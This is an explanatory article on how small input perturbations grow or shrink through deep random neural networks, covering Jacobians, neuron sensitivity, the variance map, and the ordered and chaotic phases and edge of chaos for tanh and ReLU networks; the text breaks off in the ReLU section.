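# How small input changes travel through deep random neural networks, and when they keep their size

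## Random networks, small changes and how their size is measured

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, into another, such as a score for each object the image might show. It works in layers, each of which computes a new list from the previous one, and a deep network has many layers. If the input changes slightly, the later lists usually change too, and each layer may enlarge or reduce the change. These effects compound, so a change that grows by 5 per cent at each of a hundred layers ends up about 130 times its original size, and one that shrinks by 5 per cent at each layer ends up at less than a hundredth of its original size.

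Research on signal propagation deals with this compounding, mostly in random networks, which are untrained networks whose adjustable numbers are drawn at random. Its central question is which random networks keep a small change, or perturbation, at roughly its original size through many layers. The answer also matters for training, because the corrections that adjust a network travel back through the same layers.

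### Layers, activation functions and random weights

The standard model is the fully connected network, also known as the multilayer perceptron. Each of its units, or neurons, takes the outputs of all the neurons in the layer before, multiplies each output by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant of its own, the bias. The result is the neuron's pre-activation. A fixed function φ, the activation function, then turns the pre-activation into the neuron's output. If z_j(ℓ) stands for the pre-activation of neuron j in layer ℓ, one rule defines the whole network:

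z_i(ℓ+1) = Σ_j W_ij φ(z_j(ℓ)) + b_i

Here W_ij is the weight on the connection from neuron j to neuron i, b_i is the bias of neuron i, and the sum runs over all N neurons of layer ℓ. Every layer has its own weights and biases. The number of neurons in a layer is its width, and the number of layers is the network's depth.

The activation function decides how much of a small change in a neuron's pre-activation survives in its output. Four functions recur in the literature.

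| Function | Output for pre-activation z | Effect on a small change of z |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | z if z is positive, otherwise 0 | Passes unchanged for positive z, disappears for negative z |
| Leaky ReLU | z if z is positive, otherwise αz, with α a small slope such as 0.1 | Passes unchanged for positive z, shrinks by the factor α for negative z |
| tanh | A smooth S-shaped curve from −1 to 1 | Passes almost unchanged near z = 0, nearly disappears for large positive or negative z |
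| sign | 1 if z is positive, −1 if z is negative | Disappears, unless z crosses 0 and the output jumps by 2 |

With the tanh function, the effect of a small change depends on where on the curve it starts. Raising a pre-activation from 0 to 0.1 raises the output by almost 0.1, but raising it from 3 to 3.1 raises the output by only 0.0009, because the curve there is nearly flat, or saturated. The textbook *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) describes ReLU as the most popular choice in deep networks. On/off functions such as sign came first and are no longer used in deep learning practice, but they remain important in theory because they have no useful slope.

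A network's weights are set to random values before training because equal weights would make all the neurons in a layer perform the same computation. Training would then adjust those neurons in the same way, so the layer would behave as if it had a single neuron. In the usual theoretical model, each weight is drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and variance σ_w²/N, and each bias is drawn independently with mean zero and variance σ_b². According to *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, other distributions with the same mean and variance give results that differ by an amount proportional to one over the width, so the Gaussian shape matters little in wide layers. In practice, engineers normally set all biases to zero at the start, as *Optimal Initialization in Depth* (2026) points out, since random weights alone are enough to make the neurons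 differ. Theorists, however, keep σ_b² as a second adjustable quantity.

The division by N compensates for the number of terms in the sum. Suppose the N incoming outputs all have size 1 and the weights have variance 1. The products have random signs and partly cancel, so their sum has a typical size of √N, or about 10 with 100 inputs and about 100 with 10,000. Tanh neurons would then be far out on the flat parts of their curve, and further out in wider layers. With weights of variance σ_w²/N, the sum has a typical size of σ_w at any width. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (Poole, Lahiri and colleagues, 2016) gives this reason for the scaling. The biases need no such division because each neuron has only one. The scaling also makes networks of different widths comparable, since the same σ_w² gives each neuron input of the same strength.

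### Measuring the difference between two inputs

To follow a perturbation, one sends two nearly equal inputs, x and x′, through the same network and compares the results layer by layer. The inputs might be a photograph and a copy with slightly altered pixels. Both meet exactly the same weights and biases, so any difference in a later layer comes from the difference between the inputs. The biases even drop out when one subtracts one set of pre-activations from the other:

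z_i − z_i′ = Σ_j W_ij [φ(z_j) − φ(z_j′)]

The change at each neuron is therefore a weighted sum of the changes at the neurons feeding it. Biases still affect this change indirectly, because they shift neurons to steeper or flatter parts of the activation function.

A layer with N neurons has N such changes, and there is more than one way to combine them into a single number. The most obvious is the total length of the difference, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. But this length also depends on the layer's width, which is a drawback. For example, if each neuron in a layer of 100 changes by 0.01, the total length is 0.1. If the next layer has 200 neurons, two copies of each neuron in the first, every neuron still changes by 0.01. The total length nevertheless rises by 41 per cent to 0.141 because there are more neurons, even though nothing has become more sensitive.

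Dividing the total length by √N removes this effect. The result, d, is the root-mean-square change per neuron, and it equals 0.01 in both layers of the example. Here, the size of a perturbation means d. *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024) uses the same normalisation to compare networks as their width grows, and interprets it as the size of a typical entry. *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets* (2025) states that this interpretation holds only when the change is spread over many entries. If one neuron in 100 changes by 1 and the others don't change, d is 0.1, although no neuron changes by close to 0.1. Formulas usually contain d² because the variances of independent terms add. A layer that multiplies d² by 1.21 multiplies d by 1.1.

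The remaining common measure is the angle between the two lists of pre-activations, or its cosine, the correlation C. C equals 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If both lists have the same mean square q, then 1 − C = d²/(2q). With q = 1 and d = 0.1, C is 0.995 and the angle is just under 6 degrees. *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (Caesar, 2026) calls 1 − C the decorrelation of the two inputs.

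Distance and angle can give different results when the strength of the signal changes. A layer that halves every pre-activation halves d but leaves C unchanged, so the perturbation has shrunk compared with its original size but not compared with the signal that carries it. Once the signal has settled to a steady strength, either measure can be used.

Most of the theory assumes changes so small that doubling the change at the input doubles the change at the output. Larger changes behave differently because they move neurons from one part of the activation function to another. For autoencoders, which are networks meant to reproduce their own input, *Randomly initialized autoencoders* (Berlyand, Sarapin and colleagues, 2026) defines one critical condition for small changes and another for changes of any size.

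### What it means for a change to reach the output

In the strict sense, a perturbation reaches the output if it arrives there at about its original size. A weaker requirement is that it can still be detected. In exact arithmetic without noise, almost any perturbation would meet this weaker requirement, since a final layer with large weights could magnify even a very faint difference. But computers store numbers with limited precision, so rounding can erase a small enough difference. *Induced Numerical Instability* (2026) gives the maximum relative rounding error as 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006, for the common 32-bit format and 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005, for the 16-bit format float16. If neurons have values near 1 and a change of 0.001 halves in every layer, the change fails the strict requirement after one layer, when it has also shrunk to about the rounding error of float16. It takes about 14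 layers to shrink to that of the 32-bit format.

Coarser rounding of neurons' outputs reduces the depth at which a network can be trained. In *A Mean Field Theory of Quantized Deep Networks*, Blumenfeld, Gilboa and Soudry (2019) calculated that when neurons can output only a fixed number of different values, the greatest trainable depth grows roughly as that number to the power 1.82. Doubling the number of values therefore allows about three and a half times as many layers.

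Rounding also creates differences of its own. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) perturbed the inputs of two trained language models, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, by widely varying amounts. The smallest changes vanished. Somewhat larger ones survived the first rounding, but rounding errors then grew through the layers and dominated the output. The output reflected the actual difference between the inputs only when the changes were larger still. In Llama, a perturbation of 0.1 grew more in some directions than in others, as the model's derivatives predict, but at 10⁻¹⁰ this dependence on direction largely disappeared. These are trained models with a more complicated architecture, so the thresholds do not carry over to random fully connected networks. The experiment does show, however, that a large difference at the output does not prove that the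 original change got through.

### Mean, median and typical value

Two random networks with the same width, depth and variances have different weights, so they scale the same perturbation by different amounts. Describing the change at the output with a single number therefore requires averaging over networks, and the choice of average can reverse the conclusion.

Caesar gives an example in which each layer multiplies the squared size of a perturbation by either 1.1 or 0.9, with equal probability. The mean over many networks stays at its starting value, because the average of 1.1 and 0.9 is 1. But a network with equal numbers of both factors multiplies the squared size by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 for every two layers, which leaves about 0.6 of the original after 100 layers. The median across networks is also about 0.6, and the squared size has fallen in about 69 per cent of them. Growth in the remaining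 networks, where the factor 1.1 came up more often, keeps the mean at its starting value.

The typical value of the squared size is its geometric mean over networks, found by averaging its logarithm and then exponentiating the result. The logarithm turns a product of many factors into a sum, so a few very large products affect the typical value much less than they affect the ordinary mean. In the example the typical value equals the median, and in real random networks it is close to it. Caesar argues that the typical value is the relevant quantity in practice, because a practitioner trains one network, not the average of thousands. In the limit of infinitely wide layers, the typical value equals the mean, because all networks with the same variances multiply the perturbation by the same amount.

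The mean change can be far larger than the median. Islam and colleagues increased a tiny perturbation in small steps and divided each resulting change in the model's internal output by the length of the step. For Llama on questions from the TruthfulQA dataset, the median of this ratio was zero and the mean was about 8.8 million, because most steps changed nothing and a few caused sudden jumps.

### Why untrained networks, and where the question comes from

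Training starts from the random weights and alters them step by step, so it has little information to use if the network loses its input at the start. Researchers also study untrained networks because the mathematics is tractable. In a wide layer, each pre-activation is a sum of many independent random terms, so it is nearly Gaussian, and a few averages can describe thousands of neurons. Training destroys this independence by making the weights depend on the data and on one another. Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks*, write that the classical methods of statistical physics apparently fall short of describing how deep networks learn in general, and that simplified linear or untrained models have supplied some of the first answers about depth. Poole and colleagues add that random weights impose no structure beyond their means and variances, so whatever the analysis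 finds is due to depth itself. However, results about random networks are certain to apply only at the start of training.

Research on how small changes travel through random networks is older than deep learning. It grew out of work on recurrent networks, whose neurons feed back into one another so that the network's state evolves over time. *Path Integral Approach to Random Neural Networks* (Crisanti and Sompolinsky, 2018) traces this class of models to Amari in 1972. In 1988 Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers showed that a large recurrent network with random connections switches from steady to chaotic activity when the gain, the strength with which inputs drive each neuron, passes a critical value. In the chaotic state, tiny differences grow exponentially even though every neuron follows a fixed rule. *Efficient coding with chaotic neural networks* (Kadmon, 2024) describes this as the first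 mathematical explanation of how reliable units can produce irregular activity, and explains that "edge of chaos" refers to networks tuned close to the transition. A recurrent network resembles a very deep layered network with the same weights in every layer, and *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) applied the term to layered networks, where signals die out below a critical gain and persist above it. Poole and colleagues then followed pairs of inputs through deep networks with random Gaussian weights and biases, and mapped which variances make nearby inputs converge and which make them separate. Much of the theory now concerns how networks change during training, as *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) recounts. The older question is still partly open, and Caesar returned to it in November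 2026 because calculations and simulations had disagreed about where the edge of chaos lies in networks of realistic width.

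## One layer: the Jacobian and the sensitivity of a neuron

How much one layer enlarges or shrinks a perturbation depends on the slopes of its neurons' activation functions and on the weights that lead to the next layer. For small changes, a matrix called the Jacobian combines the two. The length of each row measures how strongly one neuron reacts to the layer before it.

### The first-order rule

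Suppose neuron j has pre-activation z_j for one input and z_j + δ_j for a slightly different one. Its output then changes by φ(z_j + δ_j) − φ(z_j), where φ is the activation function. If φ is smooth and δ_j is small, its curve is nearly straight between the two points, so the output changes by about φ′(z_j)δ_j, where φ′ is the slope of φ. For tanh, the slope is 1 − tanh²(z), which equals 1 at z = 0 and falls towards 0 on both sides.

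The change at a neuron in the next layer is the weighted sum of these output changes:

δ_i(ℓ+1) ≈ Σ_j W_ij φ′(z_j) δ_j(ℓ)

In matrix notation this is δ(ℓ+1) ≈ W·D·δ(ℓ), where D is a diagonal matrix with the slopes φ′(z_j) on its diagonal. D scales each neuron's change by that neuron's slope, and W then takes weighted sums of the results. The product W·D is the layer's Jacobian. Each row of the Jacobian corresponds to a receiving neuron and each column to a sending neuron (*Explaining generalization in deep learning*, 2021). The slopes depend on the pre-activations, so the Jacobian depends on the input.

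The rule is an approximation with an error on the order of the squared length of δ, according to Tanner's Oxford lecture slides, *Random DNN*. Halving a small perturbation therefore halves the predicted change but cuts the error to about a quarter.

### A layer of three neurons

Three tanh neurons with pre-activations 0, 1 and 2 have slopes 1, 0.420 and 0.071, so the third is close to saturation. Their outputs go to three neurons in the next layer, A, B and C. Multiplying each weight by the slope of the sending neuron gives the Jacobian.

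| Receiving neuron | Weights | Row of the Jacobian |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0.5, −1 | 1, 0.210, −0.071 |
| B | −0.5, 1, 1 | −0.5, 0.420, 0.071 |
| C | 0.5, −1, 0.5 | 0.5, −0.420, 0.035 |

If the first and third pre-activations rise by 0.01 and the second falls by 0.01, the rule gives 0.01 − 0.0021 − 0.0007 = 0.0072 for neuron A. The next table compares the rule with the exact result for this perturbation and for one 100 times larger.

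| | Changes of 0.01: rule | Changes of 0.01: exact | Changes of 1: rule | Changes of 1: exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00719 | 0.00718 | 0.719 | 0.350 |
| B | −0.00849 | −0.00853 | −0.849 | −1.111 |
| C | 0.00955 | 0.00958 | 0.955 | 1.158 |
| Size d | 0.00847 | 0.00849 | 0.847 | 0.948 |

For the small perturbation, every entry is within half a per cent of the exact value. For the large one, the rule gives twice the true change at A and too little at B and C. The first sending neuron moves from 0 to 1, where the curve flattens, so its output rises by 0.76 instead of the predicted 1. The second moves from 1 to 0, where the curve steepens, so its output falls by 0.76 instead of the predicted 0.42. These two errors add up at A and partly cancel at B and C. The predicted overall size d is only 11 per cent too low, so the rule can get the size of a perturbation roughly right even when its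 values for individual neurons are badly wrong.

### The sensitivity of one neuron

The per-neuron sensitivity s_i is the length of row i of the Jacobian:

s_i² = Σ_j W_ij² φ′(z_j)²

In the example, the sensitivity is 1.02 for A, 0.66 for B and 0.65 for C. Sensitivity is the largest possible ratio between the neuron's change and the length of the incoming change. The incoming perturbation of 0.01 per neuron has a length of 0.0173, so A could have changed by up to 0.0177. It changed by only 0.0072 because the three contributions did not all have the same sign.

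The sensitivity also gives the typical response to random changes. If the incoming changes are independent, with mean zero and typical size d, the neuron's own change has typical size s_i × d. A neuron with sensitivity near 1 therefore typically changes about as much as the neurons feeding it. The largest response is √N times the typical one, because changes of typical size d in N inputs have a total length of about √N × d.

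Shibata, Ejima and colleagues (2020), in *Sensitivity*, gave the name "sensitivity" to a closely related index that each neuron can compute from its own weights and activity. They proposed a learning rule that adjusts the index's average over time to 1 in every neuron. When they applied the rule to a recurrent network with small random initial weights, the logarithm of the root-mean-square sensitivity over all neurons matched the network's maximum Lyapunov exponent, the long-run growth rate of a perturbation, until the exponent reached zero. Shibata (2025), in *Dynamic Reinforcement Learning for Actors*, used a threshold of 1.3 instead of 1 in a navigation task, because that method relies on chaotic activity to make an agent explore.

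Shibata's index measures the change in a neuron's output, so it multiplies the length of the neuron's weight vector by the neuron's own slope. A row of W·D contains the slopes of the sending neurons instead. The two measures can therefore differ widely for a single neuron. With zero biases, neuron B in the example has a pre-activation of 1.73, where the slope is 0.12, and its weight vector has length 1.5. Its Shibata index is 0.18, while its row of W·D has length 0.66. Over a wide layer, the mean squares of the two measures agree if the sending and receiving layers have the same distribution of pre-activations, because the mean squared slope is then the same in both layers.

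### The average over random weights

The growth of a perturbation follows from squaring the first-order rule. The square of a sum of N terms contains N squares and N(N − 1) products of different terms. When the weights are independent and have mean zero, the products are as often positive as negative, and they vanish on average. Only the squares remain. Each squared weight has the average value σ_w²/N, so the expected squared change at any receiving neuron is

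σ_w² × (1/N) Σ_j φ′(z_j)² δ_j²

If large changes are no more common at steep neurons than at flat ones, the average of the product equals the product of the averages. In a wide layer the squared size d² is then multiplied by

χ = σ_w² E[φ′(z)²]

where E denotes the average over the Gaussian distribution of pre-activations. This is the growth factor, and it equals the mean square of the per-neuron sensitivity. Poole and colleagues obtained it by averaging over the perturbation, the weights and the pre-activations. Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017), in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, describe the same quantity as the mean squared singular value of a layer's Jacobian. They add that such an average guarantees nothing about the direction that grows or shrinks the most.

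The three-neuron layer is too small for the averages to be accurate. Its nine weights have a mean square of 2/3, which corresponds to σ_w² = 2, and its three slopes have a mean square of 0.394, so the formula gives a growth factor of 0.79. The actual mean square of the three sensitivities is lower, at 0.64, because the weights leaving the steepest neuron happen to be smaller than average. The layer multiplied the squared size of the perturbation in the example by 0.72.

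### Slope and sensitivity are different things

The slope φ′(z) describes one neuron's activation function, whereas the sensitivity combines many slopes with many weights. For example, ReLU's slope is either 1 or 0, so the activation function can't enlarge a change. If pre-activations are spread evenly around zero, half the neurons pass a small change on intact and half pass on nothing. The mean squared slope is then 1/2, and χ equals 1 when σ_w² = 2, because larger weights on the connections from the active half make up for the inactive half.

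This compensation happens in the sum at each receiving neuron. In a wide ReLU layer with σ_w² = 2, almost every row of W·D has a length near 1, because each receiving neuron gets input from about the same share of active senders. Shibata's index varies much more across the same layer, with a value of 0 for about half the neurons and near √2 for the rest. The mean square is 1 in both cases.

The formula uses the average of the squared slope, not the square of the average slope. For ReLU the average slope is 1/2, and using its square, 1/4, would give the wrong critical weight variance of 4. With that variance, the squared size of a small perturbation would double in every layer. The correct critical variance is σ_w² = 2, so σ_w = √2, the value Tanner lists for ReLU in *Controlling the variance of the Jacobian's spectrum*.

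The same weight variance also preserves signal strength in a ReLU network without biases. *Initialization of ReLUs for Dynamical Isometry* (Burkholz and Dubatovka, 2018) showed that it preserves the expected squared signal exactly at any width. He and colleagues had recommended this initialization for ReLU, with zero biases and weights of mean zero and variance 2/N.

For ReLU, the mean squared slope does not depend on signal strength, because the slope depends only on the sign of the pre-activation. For hard tanh, which Pennington and colleagues analysed, the mean squared slope changes with signal strength. Hard tanh equals z between −1 and 1 and is constant outside that range, so its slope is either 1 or 0 and its mean squared slope is the share of pre-activations within the range. If the pre-activations have a standard deviation of 0.5, that share is about 95 per cent, and σ_w² must be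 1.05 for χ to equal 1. At a standard deviation of 1, the share falls to 68 per cent and the required σ_w² rises to 1.46. At 2, the share is 38 per cent and the required σ_w² is 2.61. The mean squared slope of smooth tanh also depends on signal strength. It is 0.464 when the pre-activations have a variance of 1, which requires σ_w² = 2.15.

### Why width cancels from the average

*Fisher Information and Natural Gradient Learning of Random Deep Networks* (2018) notes that the weighted sum into a neuron is of order 1, even though each weight is of order 1/√N. The contributions to the sum are independent, so their variances add, and adding N of them cancels the factor of 1/N that each squared weight contributes. The same scaling therefore keeps both a neuron's input and a perturbation to it from growing or shrinking with the width N.

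If all contributions had the same sign, the change in a receiving neuron would grow with the width of the layer feeding it. Suppose σ_w² = 1, the neurons are linear (φ(z) = z), and each neuron in a layer changes by 0.01. A neuron in the next layer then changes by about 0.01 at any width if the signs are random, but with equal signs it would change by about 0.1 for a layer of 100 neurons and by about 1 for a layer of 10,000.

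Width still affects how closely a particular layer follows the average. Caesar calculated that, in a layer of N neurons, the factor multiplying the squared size of a random perturbation has a variance, relative to its mean, of about 2/N for linear neurons and 5/N for ReLU. A ReLU layer of 100 neurons therefore typically deviates from the average by about 22 per cent, and one of 10,000 neurons by about 2 per cent. The factor varies more for ReLU because it depends on which neurons happen to be active and how much of the perturbation lies on them. Even small deviations accumulate over depth in networks of limited width.

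### When contributions do not cancel

The derivation assumed weights with mean zero. If every weight also has a mean m, its average square rises from σ_w²/N to σ_w²/N + m². For independent random changes, the mean squared sensitivity becomes

(σ_w² + N m²) E[φ′(z)²]

Consider 10,000 linear neurons with σ_w² = 1, so that each weight has a standard deviation of 0.01, and let the weights have mean m = 0.001. This mean raises the growth factor for random changes by only 1 per cent. But if all the neurons rise together by 0.01, it adds 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.1 to every receiving neuron, and the perturbation becomes about ten times larger in a single layer. A mean far smaller than the spread of the weights can therefore dominate the response to a uniform shift. When m is zero, a uniform shift grows no faster than a random change, because the weights have random signs.

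A perturbation can also have entries proportional to the weights of one receiving neuron. In the same layer with m = 0, a perturbation of size 0.01 has a total length of 1, so if it is aligned in this way, that neuron changes by about 1 instead of 0.01. The other neurons have independent weights, so they still change by about 0.01. The size of the perturbation across the next layer rises only to about 0.014, because one neuron contributes little to an average over 10,000. Someone who knows the weights can construct such a perturbation, but one chosen independently of them will almost never resemble it. Many neurons can also amplify the same direction together, and such directions matter more for the worst case.

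Alignment with the signal has the opposite effect in a tanh layer. Suppose that all pre-activations become 1 per cent larger in magnitude, as might happen if an image gained contrast. The largest changes then occur at the neurons with the largest pre-activations, where the curve is flattest. Caesar's formula for this case replaces the mean squared slope by

(1 − r²) E[φ′(z)²] + r² E[φ′(z)² z²]/q

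where r is the correlation between the perturbation and the signal, and q is the variance of the pre-activations. With q = 1, the first average is 0.464 and the second is 0.108. At σ_w² = 2.15, an unaligned perturbation keeps its size, while a perfectly aligned one shrinks to 48 per cent of its size in one layer. A weak alignment matters little because r enters as a square: at r = 0.1 the squared size falls by less than 1 per cent. For random perturbations r is typically about 1/√N. In a ReLU layer such alignment has no effect on the average, since the slope is the same for all positive pre-activations.

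### Where the linear rule fails

Caesar also gives an expression that holds for perturbations of any size. With Gaussian weights, the expected squared size in the next layer is exactly

σ_w² × (1/N) Σ_j [φ(z_j) − φ(z_j′)]²

The linear rule replaces each difference in the brackets with the slope at the starting point times the change in pre-activation. Its accuracy depends on how close that slope is to the average slope between the old and new pre-activations.

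For tanh, the curvature limits the error at a neuron to at most 0.385 δ_j². A change of 0.01 gives an error of no more than 0.00004, but a change of 1 can give an error of up to about 0.34. This happens when a pre-activation falls from 1.05 to 0.05, where the output falls by 0.73 but the rule gives 0.39. The error is especially large when a neuron enters saturation, where the rule overestimates the change, or leaves it, where the rule underestimates the change. If a pre-activation rises from 0 to 3, the output rises by only 0.995, but the rule gives 3. If it falls from 3 to 0, the output falls by the same 0.995, but the rule gives 0.03. Since a tanh output cannot change by more than 2, the typical size in the next layer cannot exceed 2σ_w, however large the perturbation is.

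ReLU is linear on each side of its kink at zero, so the linear rule is exact for every neuron whose pre-activation stays on the same side, even if the change is large. The rule is wrong for neurons that cross zero. If a pre-activation falls from 0.005 to −0.005, the output falls by 0.005, but the rule gives a fall of 0.01. If it rises from −0.005 to 0.005, the output rises by 0.005, but the rule gives no change. Even a small perturbation makes some neurons cross. When the pre-activations have variance 1, a perturbation of size 0.01 moves about 0.3 per cent of the neurons across zero, one of size 0.1 moves about 3 per cent, and one of size 1 moves a third.

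The two kinds of error therefore shrink at different rates as perturbations become smaller. Caesar's one-layer formulas give the following average losses of squared size when the two inputs have equal signal strength, the pre-activations have variance 1, and the weights exactly preserve the size of an extremely small change.

| Size of the perturbation | Loss in a ReLU layer | Loss in a tanh layer |
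|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.21% | 0.0016% |
| 0.1 | 2.1% | 0.16% |

Making the perturbation ten times smaller makes the relative error ten times smaller for ReLU and a hundred times smaller for tanh. In a ReLU layer, the share of neurons that cross the kink shrinks in proportion to the perturbation. In a tanh layer, the relative correction to the average shrinks with the square of the perturbation. For a perturbation of size 1, the loss in a ReLU layer reaches 22 per cent.

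The rule fails for the sign function because its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, so under W·D, no change would pass through. The sensitivity of on/off neurons must therefore be defined by how often they switch.

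## Many wide layers: when a small change shrinks, grows or keeps its size

One wide layer multiplies the squared size of a small perturbation by the growth factor χ. A deep network repeats this multiplication, so the perturbation shrinks if χ is below 1, grows if χ is above 1 and keeps its size if χ equals 1. This factor depends on the weights and, for activation functions such as tanh, on the signal strength. Mean-field theory, which is exact for infinitely wide layers, predicts the signal strength and χ from the variances σ_w² and σ_b².

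### From one layer to L layers

Each layer applies its Jacobian to the small change that it receives. The Jacobian of the whole network is therefore the product of the layers' Jacobians:

J = W(L) D(L−1) W(L−1) D(L−2) ⋯ W(1) D(0)

Here W(ℓ) contains the weights leading into layer ℓ, and D(ℓ) has the slopes of layer ℓ on its diagonal. Each entry of J is a sum over all paths from one input neuron to one output neuron. With 10 layers of 100 neurons, the sum has 10¹⁸ terms.

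The average growth is much easier to find than the individual entries. Suppose a perturbation reaches layer ℓ with size d(ℓ). The weights leading to the next layer are independent of everything that happened earlier, including the perturbation, so the one-layer calculation applies and the expected squared size becomes χ d(ℓ)². The layer after that has new independent weights, and the same argument applies again. After L layers,

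d(L)² = χ^L d(0)², or d(L) = χ^(L/2) d(0)

With χ = 1.21, for example, the size reaches 6.7 times its original value after 20 layers.

With infinitely wide layers, this rule holds for every network as well as for the average. Real networks deviate from it increasingly with depth, so *Dropout Universality* (2026) limits the theory to networks wide enough for the pre-activations to be nearly Gaussian, but not so deep that departures from the Gaussian shape build up and dominate.

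### The variance map

The signal strength q is the mean square of the pre-activations in a layer. It follows a rule of its own, which comes from the same averaging over random weights as χ. The weights contribute σ_w² times the mean squared output of the previous layer, and the bias adds σ_b². The result is the variance map:

q(ℓ+1) = σ_w² E[φ(√q(ℓ) ζ)²] + σ_b²

Here ζ is a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and variance 1, so √q ζ has the same distribution as the pre-activations in a layer with signal strength q.

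A fixed point, written q*, is a value that the map leaves unchanged. For tanh networks, Poole and colleagues found that any bias variance above zero gives exactly one non-zero fixed point, and that the signal approaches it from any starting strength. Without biases, every signal shrinks to zero if σ_w is below 1. If σ_w is above 1, weak signals grow and strong ones shrink toward the same non-zero q*.

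For example, in a tanh network with σ_w² = 1.761 and σ_b² = 0.05, a signal of strength 1 falls to 0.74 after one layer and then to 0.65, 0.61 and 0.59, approaching the fixed point q* = 0.570. Near the fixed point, each layer reduces the deviation from q* to about 52 per cent of its previous size. In Poole and colleagues' simulations of tanh networks with 1,000 neurons per layer, the signal strength often settled within 4 layers.

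Once the signal has settled, every layer has the same growth factor:

χ = σ_w² E[φ′(√q* ζ)²]

In the example, the mean squared slope at q* = 0.570 is 0.568, so χ is 1.761 × 0.568 = 1.00. Before the signal settles, the mean squared slope differs from layer to layer, so each layer has its own growth factor, and the total growth is the product of these factors. This usually affects only the first few layers of a tanh network.

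The same settling process removes any alignment between the perturbation and the signal. According to Caesar, each layer multiplies their correlation by a fixed number, also about 0.52 for this network. A change in contrast, which starts out aligned with the signal, therefore behaves like an unaligned perturbation after a few layers.

### The ordered and the chaotic phase

The table compares three tanh networks with the same bias variance, 0.05, but different weight variances. The last column gives the size of a very small perturbation after 20 layers, relative to its original size, for a signal that has already settled.

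| σ_w² | Steady signal q* | Mean squared slope | χ | Relative size after 20 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.06 |
| 1.761 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.43 | 0.40 | 1.21 | 6.7 |

Tripling the weight variance raises χ by only about 60 per cent. Larger weights amplify each change more, but they also strengthen the signal, which pushes more neurons onto the flat parts of the tanh curve.

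The network with χ = 0.76 is in the ordered phase, where the outputs for different inputs converge. The network with χ = 1.21 is in the chaotic phase, where the outputs for nearly equal inputs move apart. At steady signal strength, 1 − C is proportional to d², where C is the correlation between the two signals, so for nearly equal inputs each layer also multiplies 1 − C by χ. After a small disturbance, C therefore returns to 1 in the ordered phase (χ < 1) and moves further from 1 in the chaotic phase (χ > 1).

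In the ordered phase, a deep network gives almost the same output for every input. *On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training* (Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau, 2019) plots the outputs of random tanh and ReLU networks with 20 layers of 300 neurons, for inputs in the unit square. With variances from the ordered phase, the outputs are nearly constant across the square.

In the chaotic phase of a tanh network, growth by χ applies only while the difference is small. The growth later stops because tanh outputs are bounded, and C settles at a value C* below 1 that does not depend on how similar the inputs were. Poole and colleagues explain C* as a balance between the biases, which are the same for every input and make the signals more alike, and the weights and nonlinear activation function, which make them less alike. As the weights grow at a fixed bias variance, C*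 falls from 1 towards 0, where the two signals are unrelated. Hayou and colleagues point out that with infinite width and depth, the output of a chaotic tanh network is discontinuous at every input.

Poole and colleagues also sent a circle of inputs through tanh networks with 1,000 neurons per layer. Each short piece of the circle is a small difference between neighbouring inputs, so each layer should stretch it by a factor of √χ. In the chaotic phase, the curve's length grew exponentially with depth, as the theory predicts, and the curve became tangled. Poole and colleagues call this "transient chaos" because the network has finitely many layers, whereas chaos usually describes a system that runs indefinitely.

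### The edge of chaos for tanh

The edge of chaos consists of the variances for which χ equals 1. Two conditions define it: the signal must be steady, and the mean squared slope must be the inverse of the weight variance. Write V(q) for the mean squared output E[φ(√q ζ)²] and P(q) for the mean squared slope E[φ′(√q ζ)²]. The condition χ = 1 gives σ_w² = 1/P(q*). Substituting this into the variance map at its fixed point gives the bias variance:

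σ_w² = 1/P(q*), σ_b² = q* − V(q*)/P(q*)

For q* = 0.570, V is 0.2953 and P is 0.5679. The weight variance is therefore 1/0.5679 = 1.761, and the bias variance is 0.570 − 0.2953/0.5679 = 0.050. Other values of q* give other pairs of variances, and together these pairs form a line.

| Steady signal q* | σ_w² on the edge | σ_b² on the edge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1.33 | 0.005 |
| 0.57 | 1.76 | 0.05 |
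| 1 | 2.15 | 0.15 |
| 1.5 | 2.53 | 0.31 |

Along the line, larger biases require larger weights. Biases strengthen the signal, which lowers the average slope, and only larger weights can compensate. An algorithm by Hayou and colleagues finds the weight variance from a given bias variance instead of a signal strength. It starts with q = 0, replaces q by σ_b² + V(q)/P(q) until q stops changing, and then sets σ_w² to 1/P(q). Hayou and colleagues also proved that the edge for tanh contains a point for every bias variance. For a typical network of limited width, the edge lies at a somewhat larger weight variance.

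The starting point of the line, with σ_w² = 1 and no biases, is a special case because its only fixed point is q* = 0. The signal approaches zero slowly, with a strength of about 1/(2ℓ) after ℓ layers. The squared size of a small unaligned perturbation shrinks at the same rate, so the perturbation keeps its size relative to the signal.

Not every activation function has an edge of chaos. The logistic sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, outputs 1/2 at z = 0. Caesar found that the formula then gives a negative bias variance for every q*, which is impossible.

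### A single point for ReLU

For ReLU, the mean squared slope is 1/2 at any signal strength, and the mean squared output is q/2. This gives

q(ℓ+1) = (σ_w²/2) q(ℓ) + σ_b², χ = σ_w²/2

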